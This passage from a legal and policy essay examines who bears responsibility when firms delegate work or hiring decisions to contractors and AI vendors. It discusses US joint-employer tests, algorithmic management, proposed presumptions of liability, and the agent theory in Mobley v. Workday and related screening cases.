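The laboratory games probably exaggerate how well people can divide blame. Bartling and Fischbacher's receivers knew exactly who could have chosen what, whereas a rejected applicant usually knows only the employer and may not realize that software was involved. She cannot blame a vendor she has never heard of, so she may at first blame only the employer. The experiments become more relevant once the employer publicly says that a vendor's algorithm made the decision.

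The stakes were also small. The extra reward for relying on the machine in Feier and colleagues' experiment was worth about 44 cents, and most participants in the games were strangers who would never deal with each other again. Companies, by contrast, have reputations, competitors and public relations departments. Feier and colleagues call their result a first indication that others need to reproduce in different settings.

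The two company surveys probably describe customers better than any other group, because customers' reactions depend largely on how they feel about the firm. Based on these surveys, a company has little reason to expect that using an algorithm will protect its reputation, though neither survey tested whether anyone would stop buying from the company.

Courts have to give reasons and apply legal rules, which should limit the influence of outrage. In the Air Canada case, for example, the tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as separately responsible. Perceived motive explained most of the leniency toward algorithms, so leniency could matter more when an applicant must prove that the employer meant to discriminate than in a disparate impact claim, which does not require proof of motive. This is especially so before a jury, since jurors are more like the survey participants than judges are.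 Feier and colleagues argue that liability rules are particularly important if people are otherwise reluctant to punish those who delegate to machines.

Regulators may receive fewer complaints as a result. Temp workers often don't complain because they don't know which company is responsible. An applicant may know that the employer rejected her and still not complain, because a low score from a computer doesn't look like prejudice. Bigman and colleagues suggest that weaker outrage might also weaken collective action against discrimination, but their studies measured judgments about invented companies and did not follow people who had lost a job to see whether they complained.

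## The joint-employer test and its limits for AI

Workers may blame a lead firm, but in US labor law their legal claim against it often depends on the joint-employer test, which decides whether a firm also employs people on another company's payroll. If a warehouse jointly employs temps from a staffing agency, they may be able to recover unpaid overtime from the warehouse when the agency has no money, and their union may be able to make the warehouse bargain over schedules. Otherwise, they have to seek both from the agency.

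The federal test for joint employment varies by statute. Under the National Labor Relations Act, which protects unions and collective bargaining, the test is based on the common law's idea of control. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the minimum wage and overtime rules, it is based on "economic reality," meaning whether the worker depends on the firm for work.

### Three grades of control

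A firm exercises direct control when its own manager tells a temp how to do the job. It has indirect control when it gets the same result through the staffing agency, for example by telling the agency's supervisor to move someone to another line. Reserved control is a right in the contract that the firm has never used, such as a right to reject any worker.

The National Labor Relations Board's *Withdrawal of 2023 Standard for Determining Joint Employer Status* (2026) sets the current joint-employer test under the National Labor Relations Act. A firm is a joint employer only if it exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one of eight things: wages, benefits, hours, hiring, discharge, discipline, supervision and direction. Indirect and reserved control can support evidence of such control but cannot replace it. The control must have a regular or continuous effect,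 and whoever claims that a firm is a joint employer must prove it.

The leading temp-agency case concerns Browning-Ferris, which ran one of the world's largest recycling plants in Milpitas, California. It employed about 60 people there, and a staffing agency, Leadpoint, supplied about 240 more. Most of Leadpoint's workers sorted material on conveyor belts, cleared jams or cleaned. In 2013 a Teamsters local asked to represent them and named both companies as their employers. The facts in the table come from the federal appeals court ruling in *Browning-Ferris Industries of California, Inc. v. NLRB* (D.C. Cir. 2018). The last column applies the wording of the 2026 rule to those facts and is not a court's finding.

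| What Browning-Ferris did or could do | Grade of control | Likely weight under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its supervisors occasionally told sorters what to remove and not to stop the line too often | Exercised | Counts as supervision only if it was more than sporadic |
| It set the three daily shifts and decided when a line ran overtime | Exercised | Arguable, because setting work hours counts but setting operating hours does not |
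| A manager emailed Leadpoint to ask for workers' dismissal | Indirect | Little, because Leadpoint decided what to do |
| It barred Leadpoint from paying more than its own staff earned for similar work, unless it agreed | Indirect | Some support, but Leadpoint set the actual wages |
| It could reject any worker "for any or no reason" | Reserved | Little, because turning a worker away is not discharge |

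A regional official decided that Leadpoint was the only employer. But in August 2015 the labor board held that Leadpoint and Browning-Ferris were joint employers. Its evidence included the emails, the pay limit and Browning-Ferris's control over the speed of the sort lines.

The appeals court agreed in 2018 that the board could consider reserved and indirect control, including control "filtered through an intermediary," as quoted in National Law Review. Judge Patricia Millett wrote that an absolute rule against considering indirect control would "flout reality," according to XpertHR's *Joint Employment Test Heads Back to NLRB After DC Circuit's Mixed Ruling*. But the court sent the case back because the board had not kept its use of indirect control within common-law limits. The law firm Seyfarth noted that the ruling seemed to leave open whether reserved or indirect control could be enough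 by itself.

### The four factors in wage law

In April 2026 the Department of Labor (2026) proposed a four-factor test for cases in which one company supplies workers to another. It would ask whether the second firm:

- hires or fires the worker,
- supervises and controls the worker's schedule or conditions to a substantial degree,
- sets the rate and method of pay, and
- keeps the employment records.

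If all four answers agree, they would create a "substantial likelihood" that the firm is, or is not, a joint employer. Reserved control could count, but less than exercised control.

At the recycling plant, the factors suggest that Leadpoint was the only employer. Leadpoint hired and dismissed the workers, set their pay and billed Browning-Ferris for their hours each week. The workers' best argument would be that Browning-Ferris supervised them, because it set the shifts and the pace of the lines. A court that gave more weight to economic dependence might be more sympathetic to the workers, since sorting waste was the plant's main business.

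The outcome was clearer in a franchise case, *Salazar v. McDonald's Corp.* (2019). Employees of a McDonald's franchisee in California sued McDonald's over unpaid overtime and missed breaks. The franchisee used McDonald's software for scheduling and payroll, and the workers blamed the software's settings for some of the underpayment. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied California's wage law and held that McDonald's was not their employer.

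Both federal tests would probably produce the same result, because the franchisee hired, supervised and paid the workers. Under the Labor Department's proposal, neither franchising itself nor a brand's quality standards would count as evidence of joint employment. If the workers were right about the software, though, some of the underpayment came from settings in a program that their employer had not written, and writing that program did not make its developer their employer.

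### Reversals since 2015

Both agencies have changed their joint-employer tests with each change of president. *Joint Employer Standard* (Kishi, 2026), a policy brief for the conservative think tank American Compass, describes most of the changes in the table. *New Guidance From the Federal Government About What Constitutes a Joint Employer* (Kerbaugh, Robins and Kebede, 2026) covers the latest ones.

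| Years | Labor board | Labor Department |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | Counts indirect and reserved control in *Browning-Ferris* | Issues guidance stressing economic dependence |
| 2017 | Briefly overrules *Browning-Ferris* | Withdraws the guidance |
| 2020 | Adopts a rule requiring direct, exercised control | Adopts a four-factor rule requiring exercised control, but a court strikes down key parts |
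| 2021 | Keeps its 2020 rule | Rescinds its 2020 rule |
| 2023–2024 | Adopts a broader rule, but a court strikes it down before it takes effect | Has no joint-employer rule |
| 2026 | Restores the text of its 2020 rule in February | Proposes a revised four-factor rule in April |

A Texas court rejected the labor board's 2023 rule because it let indirect or reserved control alone make a company a joint employer. A New York court found the Labor Department's 2020 rule too narrow and rejected it, since the rule required a company to have exercised control and the wage statute is broader than that. A company may therefore owe a temp overtime without having to bargain with her union.

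Kerbaugh and colleagues explain that the department's new proposal gives some weight to reserved control to avoid the problem that sank the 2020 rule. The department accepted comments until June 22, 2026, and does not appear to have issued a final version. Paretti and Pritchard (2026), in *DOL Releases Proposed Rule on Joint Employment Status*, think a lawsuit is highly likely if it does. The labor board's standard already faces a challenge from the Service Employees International Union in a federal appeals court, according to James and Blakely (2026) in *NLRB Withdraws 2023 Joint Employer Rule, Reinstates 2020 Standard in "Ministerial" Action*.

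The Labor Department did finalize a separate rule on November 19, 2026, about whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. The joint-employer test determines whether an employee has a second employer, whereas this rule helps determine whether the worker is an employee at all. The department's *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) called for weighing several factors, none of which had a fixed weight. Its *Employee or Independent Contractor Status Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2026) rescinds that approach and largely returns to a rule from 2021.

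Duane Morris' *Back to the Future* (2026) analyzes the version proposed in February. It explains that the two most important factors are the worker's control over the work and chance of profit or loss. If both point the same way, the worker's skill, the permanence of the relationship and the work's place in the firm's production are very unlikely to change the answer.

Dynamex's drivers could usually choose their days and routes, which would help the company under this approach, but the company controlled prices and assignments, which would help the drivers. The federal rule does not override stricter state tests such as California's. Federal courts do not have to follow it either, since a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires them to interpret statutes independently.

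### What a narrower test might cost

Business groups mainly want predictability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the independent-contractor rule because it expects that greater clarity will let employers hire contractors "with confidence." Kishi warns that a broad joint-employer test could make a franchisor liable for decisions it left to the franchisee, even if the franchisor gave only ordinary training or advice.

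Worker advocates answer that franchisees are already fully responsible for wage violations, even when a franchisor's terms made those violations more likely. The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on DOL’s proposed rule on “Joint Employer Status”* (2026) points out that current law does not automatically make a franchisor an employer. It also warns that a client with no liability has more reason to choose a contractor that bids low, underpays its workers and has no money when they sue. Roque and Shewan (2026), in *CLASP Opposes Proposed Joint Employer Rule 2026*, object that the proposal narrows the broad coverage Congress intended.

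The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on low- and middle-income workers, estimates that the joint-employer proposal would cost workers $997.6 million a year. It counts 15.14 million people working for temp agencies, contract firms and franchises, and assumes that the rule would increase their number by 2 percent and that each additional worker would lose $49 a week, or about 5 percent of pay, because of outsourcing. Those losses total $772 million a year. The institute also estimates that low-wage workers in these arrangements lose $11.28 billion a year in unpaid wages, and a 2 percent increase in that amount accounts for the other $225.6 million.

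The institute calls its 2 percent assumptions extremely cautious, but it did not measure how employers would respond. Halving both assumptions would halve the estimate. Franchise workers make up about two-thirds of the 15.14 million workers, but the German research and the study of janitors and guards that the institute cites examined work done by contractors. More than three-quarters of the estimated cost is lower pay rather than unpaid wages, and it comes from additional outsourcing that could be legal.

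The Labor Department expects no significant transfer of money from workers to employers. It concedes that some workers may find it harder to collect what they are owed, but thinks the effect is unlikely to be large. According to the institute, the department offered no evidence for that judgment.

The Economic Policy Institute's *EPI comment on DOL’s proposed rule on “Employee or Independent Contractor Status”* (2026) gives a larger estimate, $3.7 billion a year, but for the independent-contractor rule. The estimate assumes that 595,000 more workers would become independent contractors and lose $6,294 each.

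### Why a firm might supervise less

If control makes a firm liable, the firm can reduce its liability by exercising less control. Suppose a contractor underpays its workers by $400,000 a year and cannot repay them. Its client could reduce the underpayment to $100,000 by spending $50,000 on checking timesheets and correcting schedules. If this makes the client a joint employer, it also owes the remaining $100,000, for a total of $150,000. If it doesn't check, it pays nothing and the workers lose $400,000. A rule that held the client liable either way would give it a reason to check, because not checking would cost it $400,000.

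Kishi argues that franchisors have a similar reason to withdraw training and legal compliance support. Fisher Phillips' *DOL’s New Joint Employer Proposal Could Impact The Tech Industry* advises technology companies to "train your managers not to treat contracted staff like direct reports." It also recommends checking that rights reserved in a contract do not turn into actual control.

Neither source measures whether companies supervised less because of joint-employer law. In the study of fast-food chains described earlier, franchisors did not explicitly monitor whether franchisees paid lawful wages. But that study covered 2001 to 2005, long before the labor board broadened its test. The franchisors may have feared liability or seen no reason to spend money on monitoring.

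The Labor Department's proposal is meant to remove the penalty for useful supervision. Contract terms on workplace safety, background checks and legal compliance would not count as evidence of joint employment, so a client could demand safe ladders without fear of becoming a joint employer. But the proposal would not give the client a reason to demand them if it still expected to pay nothing when a worker fell.

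A company deciding whether to test its hiring software faces a different incentive, because it is already responsible for its own hiring and a test would not make it an employer. In a disparate impact case, an applicant also doesn't need to prove that the company knew about the discrimination. Testing could therefore save money by revealing a fault before many people sue. But test results, like monitoring records, can become evidence against the employer, and a company that doubts it could fix the software may prefer not to know whether it discriminates.

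A software vendor's position is more like a franchisor's. If taking part in its customers' decisions could make it liable, helping them choose cut-offs or reviewing their results would increase its risk. Its lawyers might advise it to deliver the software and stay out of how customers use it. The advice to technology companies about contracted staff makes this plausible, but it does not show that vendors or employers have cut back on testing.

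### When software gives the orders

The joint-employer test is easier to apply when a lead firm uses AI to direct a contractor's workers. Browning-Ferris influenced the sorters by setting the speed of a conveyor belt, and the labor board treated that as evidence of control. Software can set a separate pace for each worker. Schwartz describes warehouse systems that track how fast workers scan items and prompt them to speed up, and robotic carts that lead workers from task to task.

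Under the labor board's rule, a firm exercises control when it assigns particular employees their schedules, positions or tasks, instructs them how to work, or issues their performance appraisals. A lead firm appears to meet this definition if its software gives a contractor's workers their next tasks or rates their performance every week. The rule makes no exception for instructions that come from software. Because the software may run throughout every shift, the lead firm would struggle to argue that its control is sporadic.

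Cameras are a harder case. If a camera detects a driver using a phone and the lead firm sends the video to the contractor, the contractor still decides whether to discipline the driver. The labor board does not treat a report of misconduct as discipline. A firm may also refuse to let another company's employee work under its contract, so blocking the driver from the lead firm's app may not count as discharge, although a driver who cannot work without the app may see little difference.

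Ratings raise a similar problem. A lead firm exercises control if it issues each worker's appraisal, but probably not if it merely forwards customer complaints. If the lead firm requires the contractor to dismiss anyone whose rating falls below 4.6, it has effectively decided each dismissal, even though the contractor sends the letter.

Paretti and Pritchard explain that under the Labor Department's proposal, mandatory directions to a contractor may count as indirect control, but a contractor's voluntary decision to follow a recommendation does not. If a contractor accepts 99 of every 100 schedules that the lead firm's software recommends, it may simply think the schedules are good. But if contractors that reject them lose business, the recommendations are orders in practice. To show this, the workers would need to know what happened to other contractors, and the lead firm is likely to hold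 that evidence.

In one prominent example, small contractors employ drivers who deliver Amazon's parcels and follow routes from Amazon's app. In 2024 the labor board's Los Angeles office issued a complaint alleging that Amazon was a joint employer of drivers at Battle-Tested Strategies, a contractor in Palmdale, California. Amazon denies that it employs its contractors' drivers. A complaint starts a case before a judge and is not a ruling.

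The app is important evidence because giving each driver a particular sequence of deliveries looks like assigning tasks. Amazon could respond that a route only describes the work it is buying, and that the contractor decides who drives and how much they earn. The 2026 rule supports parts of both arguments, because it counts assigning individual tasks as control but does not count describing the work to be done on a project.

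Employers and worker advocates disagree about algorithmic management more generally. In Bloomberg Government's *The Department of Labor Is Right to Dump Algorithmic Management* (2026), the lawyer Alex MacDonald criticizes the department's 2024 independent-contractor rule for treating technological monitoring, such as GPS tracking, as control. He argues that a client naturally wants to know whether a contractor is doing the work, and that it may pay extra for good results without becoming the contractor's boss. He welcomes the February 2026 proposal because it does not mention algorithmic management.

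MacDonald's argument is convincing for a GPS signal that shows a customer when a delivery will arrive. It is less convincing for an app that directs the driver where to go next, because such directions fit MacDonald's own definition of control as "instructions, requirements, restrictions." Schwartz wants lawyers to use this kind of direction as evidence.

The Scaffold Initiative's *Comment on DOL Independent Contractor Classification Rule* (2026) usefully distinguishes a worker who chooses an AI tool to do a job better, and so acts like an independent business, from a platform that imposes algorithmic management on workers, and so acts like an employer. The group supported the proposed rule's focus on core factors but criticized it for not addressing AI. Workers could still argue that software's instructions are control under the rule's general wording, but they would have to do so without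 specific language about their situation to rely on.

### Why the test fits a vendor badly

Unlike the delivery drivers, the woman whose résumé the software rejected had no employer, so making a second company liable for overtime or requiring it to bargain would not help her. Discrimination law protects applicants, but it has its own rules on who counts as an employer. Employment law does not cover a tenant turned down for an apartment or a patient refused treatment.

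Even in hiring, the applicant already has a claim against the company that turned her down. She needs to know whether the vendor is also responsible, and the four factors are a poor test of that. The vendor did not supervise her or set her pay. It may have influenced whether she was hired, but the employer chose the cut-off. If the vendor also stores personnel files, it might appear to meet the records factor for every customer, although storing files has nothing to do with rejecting her.

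The labor board's rule has a similar gap. Under the rule, a firm controls hiring only if it "actually determines which particular employees will be hired." A vendor's model may end an applicant's chances by keeping their résumé from a recruiter, without determining whom the recruiter hires.

We could drop the requirement of an employment relationship and have courts ask only whether the deployer controlled the vendor's decision rule. But an employer that accepts the default settings, cannot inspect the model and has no contractual right to change it may have neither exercised nor reserved control over that rule. The test would therefore protect the employers that knew least about how they were rejecting people, and reward companies for choosing software they could not examine.

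Asking whether the vendor controlled the employer's decision does not solve the problem either, because the rejection resulted from both parties' choices. The vendor can point to the employer's cut-off and freedom to read more résumés, while the employer can point to the vendor's scores, and both accounts may be true.

### Presuming responsibility instead

Disputes over control are slow and expensive, and the firms hold most of the evidence. Drawing on 32 staffing contracts, Elmore and colleagues propose a presumption that a client is a joint employer if its contract gives it key powers over temps, such as supervision. The burden of proof would shift to the client, which could rebut the presumption with evidence that it does not act as an employer in practice. For example, a few agencies place their own managers on site and handle all supervision.

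For temp workers, this would replace a long factual dispute with a document that a court can read. Elmore and colleagues argue that courts and agencies already have the authority to adopt such a presumption. But the presumption would conflict with the labor board's current rule, which requires the worker's side to prove joint employment and counts unexercised contract rights only as supporting evidence. The board would have to change its rule first, and a later board could change it back.

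Kishi recommends that Congress write a narrower presumption into the labor and wage statutes. Exercised control would remain the normal test, but a lead firm in a high-risk industry would be presumed a joint employer if at least two of these conditions applied:

- It provides a large share of the contractor's revenue, for example more than 80 percent.
- Its contract fixes or tightly limits the contractor's wages, labor budget or staffing.
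- The contractor has failed to pay wage judgments or settlements, or has repeatedly broken wage law.

The lead firm could still show that it did not dictate any core term of employment. Training, model policies and compliance audits would never count against it, so it could check on a contractor without increasing its risk. This proposal responds to businesses' concern about predictability while still treating some arrangements with more suspicion. It would miss many temp-agency clients, though, because a large agency rarely gets most of its revenue from one customer. Firms could also rearrange their contracts to stay just below a numerical limit.

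A rebuttable presumption is the idea in joint-employer law that transfers best to AI, because a job applicant would not have to prove which company controlled each part of a system she cannot see. If she showed that a vendor's score determined whether anyone read her résumé, a court could presume that both the employer and the vendor were responsible for the screening decision, and let each present evidence to the contrary. The vendor might show that the employer had replaced the vendor's scoring rules or that recruiters read every application regardless of score. The employer could not rebut the presumption by showing that it had never asked how the software worked.

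The presumption would also give companies that now benefit from keeping little evidence a reason to keep logs, because a vendor that claims the employer changed the settings would need a log to prove it.

Neither Elmore and colleagues nor Kishi designed their proposals for AI vendors, and the conditions would have to change. A revenue test would almost never apply to a vendor with thousands of customers. A better condition might be that the vendor can change the scoring rules without the employer's approval, or that the employer cannot inspect them. Kishi's condition about unpaid judgments would carry over more easily, since a vendor that cannot pay a judgment creates the same problem as a contractor that cannot pay one.

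A software contract may be less explicit about who controls what than a staffing contract for temp workers, so its wording would be a weaker guide. Courts would need evidence of how the system operates, such as the number of low-scoring applicants whose résumés a person opened.

A presumption that applied to every software supplier would go too far. A company that sells a spreadsheet should not have to defend a hiring decision because a recruiter used it to sort names. The presumption would have to cover only products that score or reject people. Even then, legislators would need to consider whether the cost of defending lawsuits would drive out small vendors with good products. The applicant would still have to prove that her rejection was unlawful, because a presumption about who is responsible does not establish that anyone discriminated against her.

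## Treating the AI vendor as its client's agent

Discrimination law may also let a rejected applicant sue the vendor directly. The main federal statutes apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include an employer's agents. If a vendor that screens applicants is an agent in this sense, an applicant can sue it without showing that it supervised or paid anyone. *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in February 2023, is the leading test of this theory. No court has found Workday liable.

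Under this theory, the alleged agent is Workday, the company, and the software is the means by which it does the work. The theory therefore does not treat software as a legal person, and DeMott's point that a computer program cannot be an agent does not defeat the claim.

### Mobley's claim

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. Mobley holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He alleges that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. One of the jobs, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m.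 and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. He alleged that its tools relied on biased training data and on personality tests that people with anxiety and depression tend to do worse on. He claimed race discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and age and disability discrimination under other federal laws.

The weight of a hundred rejections as evidence depends on how often similar applicants succeed. In a 2025 brief, Workday quoted Mobley's estimate that employers using its platform received 266 million applications in 2023 and made 24 million offers, or about one offer for every eleven applications. If each of his applications had that chance of an offer, independently of the others, the probability of 100 straight rejections would be below 1 in 10,000. If each had only a 1 percent chance, the probability would be 37 percent. Workday also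 disputes the number of applications, citing Mobley's testimony that he could document or recall only 20. At the average rate, the probability of 20 straight rejections would be about 15 percent.

### What the July 2024 ruling decided

Mobley argued that discrimination law should cover Workday as an employment agency, an agent of its customers, or an indirect employer. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July she rejected the employment agency theory, because such agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She accepted the agent theory, so she did not decide whether Workday was an indirect employer.

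Lin's reasoning depended on the allegation that the employers had handed over a job that is traditionally theirs, deciding whom to reject and whom to interview. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that a third party that takes over such a job can be liable as the employer's agent. In one of those cases, a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin saw no reason why that company should escape liability if it had instead sold the employer a program to do the same calculation.

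The judge also limited which vendors count as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birth date and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Nor is an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did more than mechanically apply employers' criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others.

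At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The graduates could still bring a disparate impact claim against the employer, but that claim would not make the vendor liable for the discrimination it planned.

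Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday intended to disadvantage anyone. Knowing that a tool has an unequal effect is not enough to show intent. His disparate impact claims survived. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case, so Lin made no finding about what the software did.

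Workday relied on a 1993 Ninth Circuit ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable as their employer's agents. That court, which hears appeals from Lin's, had reasoned that Congress wanted to protect those with few resources, and that an employer facing liability will control its own supervisors' conduct. Lin found that neither reason applied to a large company whose customers did not tightly control its tools.

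Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) argues that an overnight rejection may only mean that the applicant failed a minimum requirement set by the employer. In an example from Workday's brief, a customer tells the software to reject anyone unwilling to relocate. That rejection could arrive at two in the morning without any AI involved. The emails are good evidence that nobody read the application, but they are not evidence of who wrote the rule.

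### Control when the client cannot see the rule

Ordinary agency law requires more than a delegated job. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, takes the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. It has four elements:

- The principal, here the employer, agrees that the agent will act for it.
- The agent acts on the principal's behalf.
- The principal has a right to control the agent.
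- The agent agrees to act, or simply does the work.

An employer seems to satisfy the first two elements by signing a contract with Workday and uploading its vacancies, and Workday satisfies the last by screening the applicants. Control is harder to establish because the employer usually cannot inspect the vendor's decision rule or supervise it as it runs. The vendor can therefore argue that it is an independent contractor rather than an agent.

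Chang, a research fellow at New York University's U.S.-Asia Law Institute, answers that the law requires only a right of control, even if the principal rarely uses it. An agent can also exercise professional judgment that the principal has no right to direct. A pension fund, for example, can hire an investment manager without approving each trade. An employer that uses Workday can reconfigure features or switch them off, audit the results, overrule a rejection, or end the contract. The employer has delegated only the moment-to-moment screening. Chang calls this arrangement "Functional Control Inversion" and finds the same logic in Lin's ruling, although Lin did not use the term.

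Some of these powers are weak evidence of control. Any customer can stop paying a supplier, so the right to cancel does not show that the vendor is an agent. An employer may also have no contractual right to an audit. The power to change settings and overrule rejections is better evidence, because the employer can use it to change who gets an interview.

Workday's defense partly supports Chang on this point. Workday says in its brief that customers can enable, disable, use or ignore the software's features and can review every application by whatever method they like. If so, customers have kept the kind of control that agency requires. But the same facts weaken the claim that they delegated screening to Workday. A plaintiff's case is therefore strongest when the employer could have stepped in but seldom did.

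The incentives therefore differ from those under the joint-employer test, where a client can avoid joint-employer status by supervising a contractor's workers less. An employer that leaves more screening to its vendor strengthens the case that the vendor is its agent, and remains liable for its own hiring.

Chang also argues that the theory can survive recent changes in federal policy. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024 but withdrew its guidance on AI hiring in January 2025. That April, the president ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. Workday could also invoke the Supreme Court's 2024 decision that courts must interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. Chang replies that the case against Workday rests on the word "agent" in the statute. Congress did not define it,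 and the Supreme Court presumes that such terms have their common-law meaning.

That answers the argument about deference well, because Lin relied on the statute's wording and on earlier cases. The question of control remains open, because Lin asked what job the employers had delegated and did not work through the Restatement's four elements. A higher court that applied them might not accept that the employers controlled Workday.

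### Vendors that decide and vendors that supply a tool

Chang separates agents from suppliers by how much weight the vendor's product carries in the decision. The table applies this test to several products.

| Product | Is the supplier an agent? |
|---|---|
| Software that rejects applicants before anyone opens their files | Yes |
| Recommendations that recruiters almost never override | Yes |
| Recommendations that recruiters treat as one input among several | No |
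| A candidate database with no scoring or filtering | No |
| A published AI model that the employer runs itself | No, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer |
| A chatbot whose answers the user reads and judges | No |

The last row comes from *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false information ChatGPT gave a journalist. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. The journalist had recognized the error within about an hour and a half and, in Chang's view, had kept the job of judging the answer.

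Recommendations are the difficult category, and much of the *Mobley* case concerns them. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." Workday says that neither this feature nor any other decides whom to reject.

Suppose two employers each receive 1,000 applications, and the feature rates 400 of each employer's applications "low." At the first employer, recruiters open 390 of the low-rated applications and interview several of those applicants. At the second, recruiters open only four. The software did the same thing for both employers, but on Chang's test Workday would probably be an agent only of the second. A vendor's legal position would depend on the habits of recruiters it does not employ and may not be able to observe.

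Chang suggests that plaintiffs can start with public evidence, such as marketing that promises to cut recruiters' screening time by a given percentage, or statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. This may be enough to get past a motion to dismiss. At trial, the best evidence would be records of which files recruiters opened, which employers probably have. The number of recommendations recruiters overruled is less informative, because a recruiter who reads every file may still agree with most of a good program's ratings.

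Chang also relies on Supreme Court decisions about biased steps in a larger process. An employer can be liable for a discriminatory test even if its final hiring figures are balanced, and for a dismissal prompted by a biased supervisor even if somebody else made the final decision. An applicant can use these cases to help show that a recommendation contributed to a rejection, but whether the company supplying the recommendation was an agent still depends on what the employer delegated.

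Chang argues that such liability would not paralyze the software industry, because staffing agencies and recruiters have faced it for decades and survived, and vendors can share the cost with customers through indemnities. The comparison with recruiters is imperfect because a recruiter's mistake affects the clients that recruiter serves, while one faulty model can produce claims from applicants to thousands of employers. Liability is therefore a greater threat to a vendor, but fixing the fault is also more valuable.

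### Tenant screening and credit reports

Tenant-screening companies have used much the same defense as Workday, with mixed results. The Fair Housing Act does not limit liability to landlords and their agents, so these cases have depended more on how far the screening company was responsible for the refusal.

Carmen Arroyo, a plaintiff in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions*, wanted her disabled son to move into her apartment. CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record based on a shoplifting charge that prosecutors had dropped. After a trial, a federal judge ruled in 2023 that CoreLogic was not liable for housing discrimination, because the landlord had chosen the screening criteria and made the decision. But the judge found that CoreLogic had broken credit-reporting law by making it too hard for Arroyo to obtain her son's file. The plaintiffs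 appealed.

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, renters in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's score relied on credit history and ignored the housing vouchers that would pay much of their rent. A judge allowed the main claims to proceed in 2023. The following year SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to restrict its scoring of voucher holders, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement set no precedent, but the two cases broadly fit Chang's distinction, since CoreLogic applied categories that the landlord had picked, while SafeRent scored applicants by its own formula.

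Applicants suing Eightfold, another hiring software vendor, have taken a different approach. Their case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, relies on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar state law. Broadly, such laws give people the right to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. Chang connects this choice to Eightfold's product. An agency claim would be harder to win because the product gives recruiters recommendations to review and does not reject anyone itself.

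The credit-reporting claim would not require the applicants to prove discrimination, and if it succeeded, future applicants could get access to the information behind their scores. It therefore addresses the loss of explanation more directly than *Mobley* does. But the court would first have to accept that Eightfold's assessments are the kind of report these laws regulate.

### California's definition of an agent

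California has written a version of the agent theory into its regulations. Since October 2025, the rules under its Fair Employment and Housing Act have defined an agent as anyone who acts for an employer, "directly or indirectly," to perform a function the employer traditionally performs. The definition applies even if an automated system makes only part of the decision.

This wording avoids the main weakness of the federal theory because it applies based on the function the vendor performs and does not require the employer to control the vendor. It also covers recommendations more easily, since a recommendation can be part of a decision. A vendor could still argue that it sold a product and performed no function on the employer's behalf.

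Judge Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers were hardly independent of one another, though Chang calls them three independent drafters and treats their agreement as strong evidence that the theory is sound. The regulators finished their definition after Lin's ruling and, as Chang notes, closely followed its language. Mobley's lawyers had every reason to write their latest complaint in terms that Lin had already accepted.

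California law became more important to the case in June 2026, when Lin let the plaintiffs pursue claims under it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that applicants may be able to use the state's law even if they live and apply for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute this. Applicants outside California might find it harder to use the state's law against a vendor based in another state.

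Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own regulated activities. An applicant may therefore be able to sue the vendor without first proving a case against each employer. Lin also removed a claim that Workday had discriminated as an employer when it used the tools to hire its own staff, but only because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

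### One vendor, many employers

Workers in fissured jobs often have trouble combining their claims, because each contractor or franchisee makes its own decisions. Someone whose restaurant manager withheld overtime pay cannot easily show that managers at a hundred other franchisees did the same thing for the same reason. When one vendor's software screens applicants for many employers, those applicants may be able to combine their claims by pointing to the screening as a single practice that affected them all.

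Lin provisionally accepted this argument for the age claim in May 2025. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed the plaintiffs to invite other applicants to join a "collective action." A collective includes only people who opt in, whereas a typical class action for damages includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. This collective was open to people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom Workday's tools had allegedly not recommended.

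Workday objected that its customers configured the software differently and that the applicants had different qualifications. Lin answered that the applicants were all alleging the same injury, having to compete "on unequal footing." They could resolve together whether Workday's system put older applicants at a disadvantage. She cited a Supreme Court observation that a class could challenge an employer's biased test on behalf of everyone it might have harmed. Her order extends that reasoning from one employer's test to a system used by many employers. Workday told her it knew of no case in which a court had approved a group spanning an unlimited number of employers.

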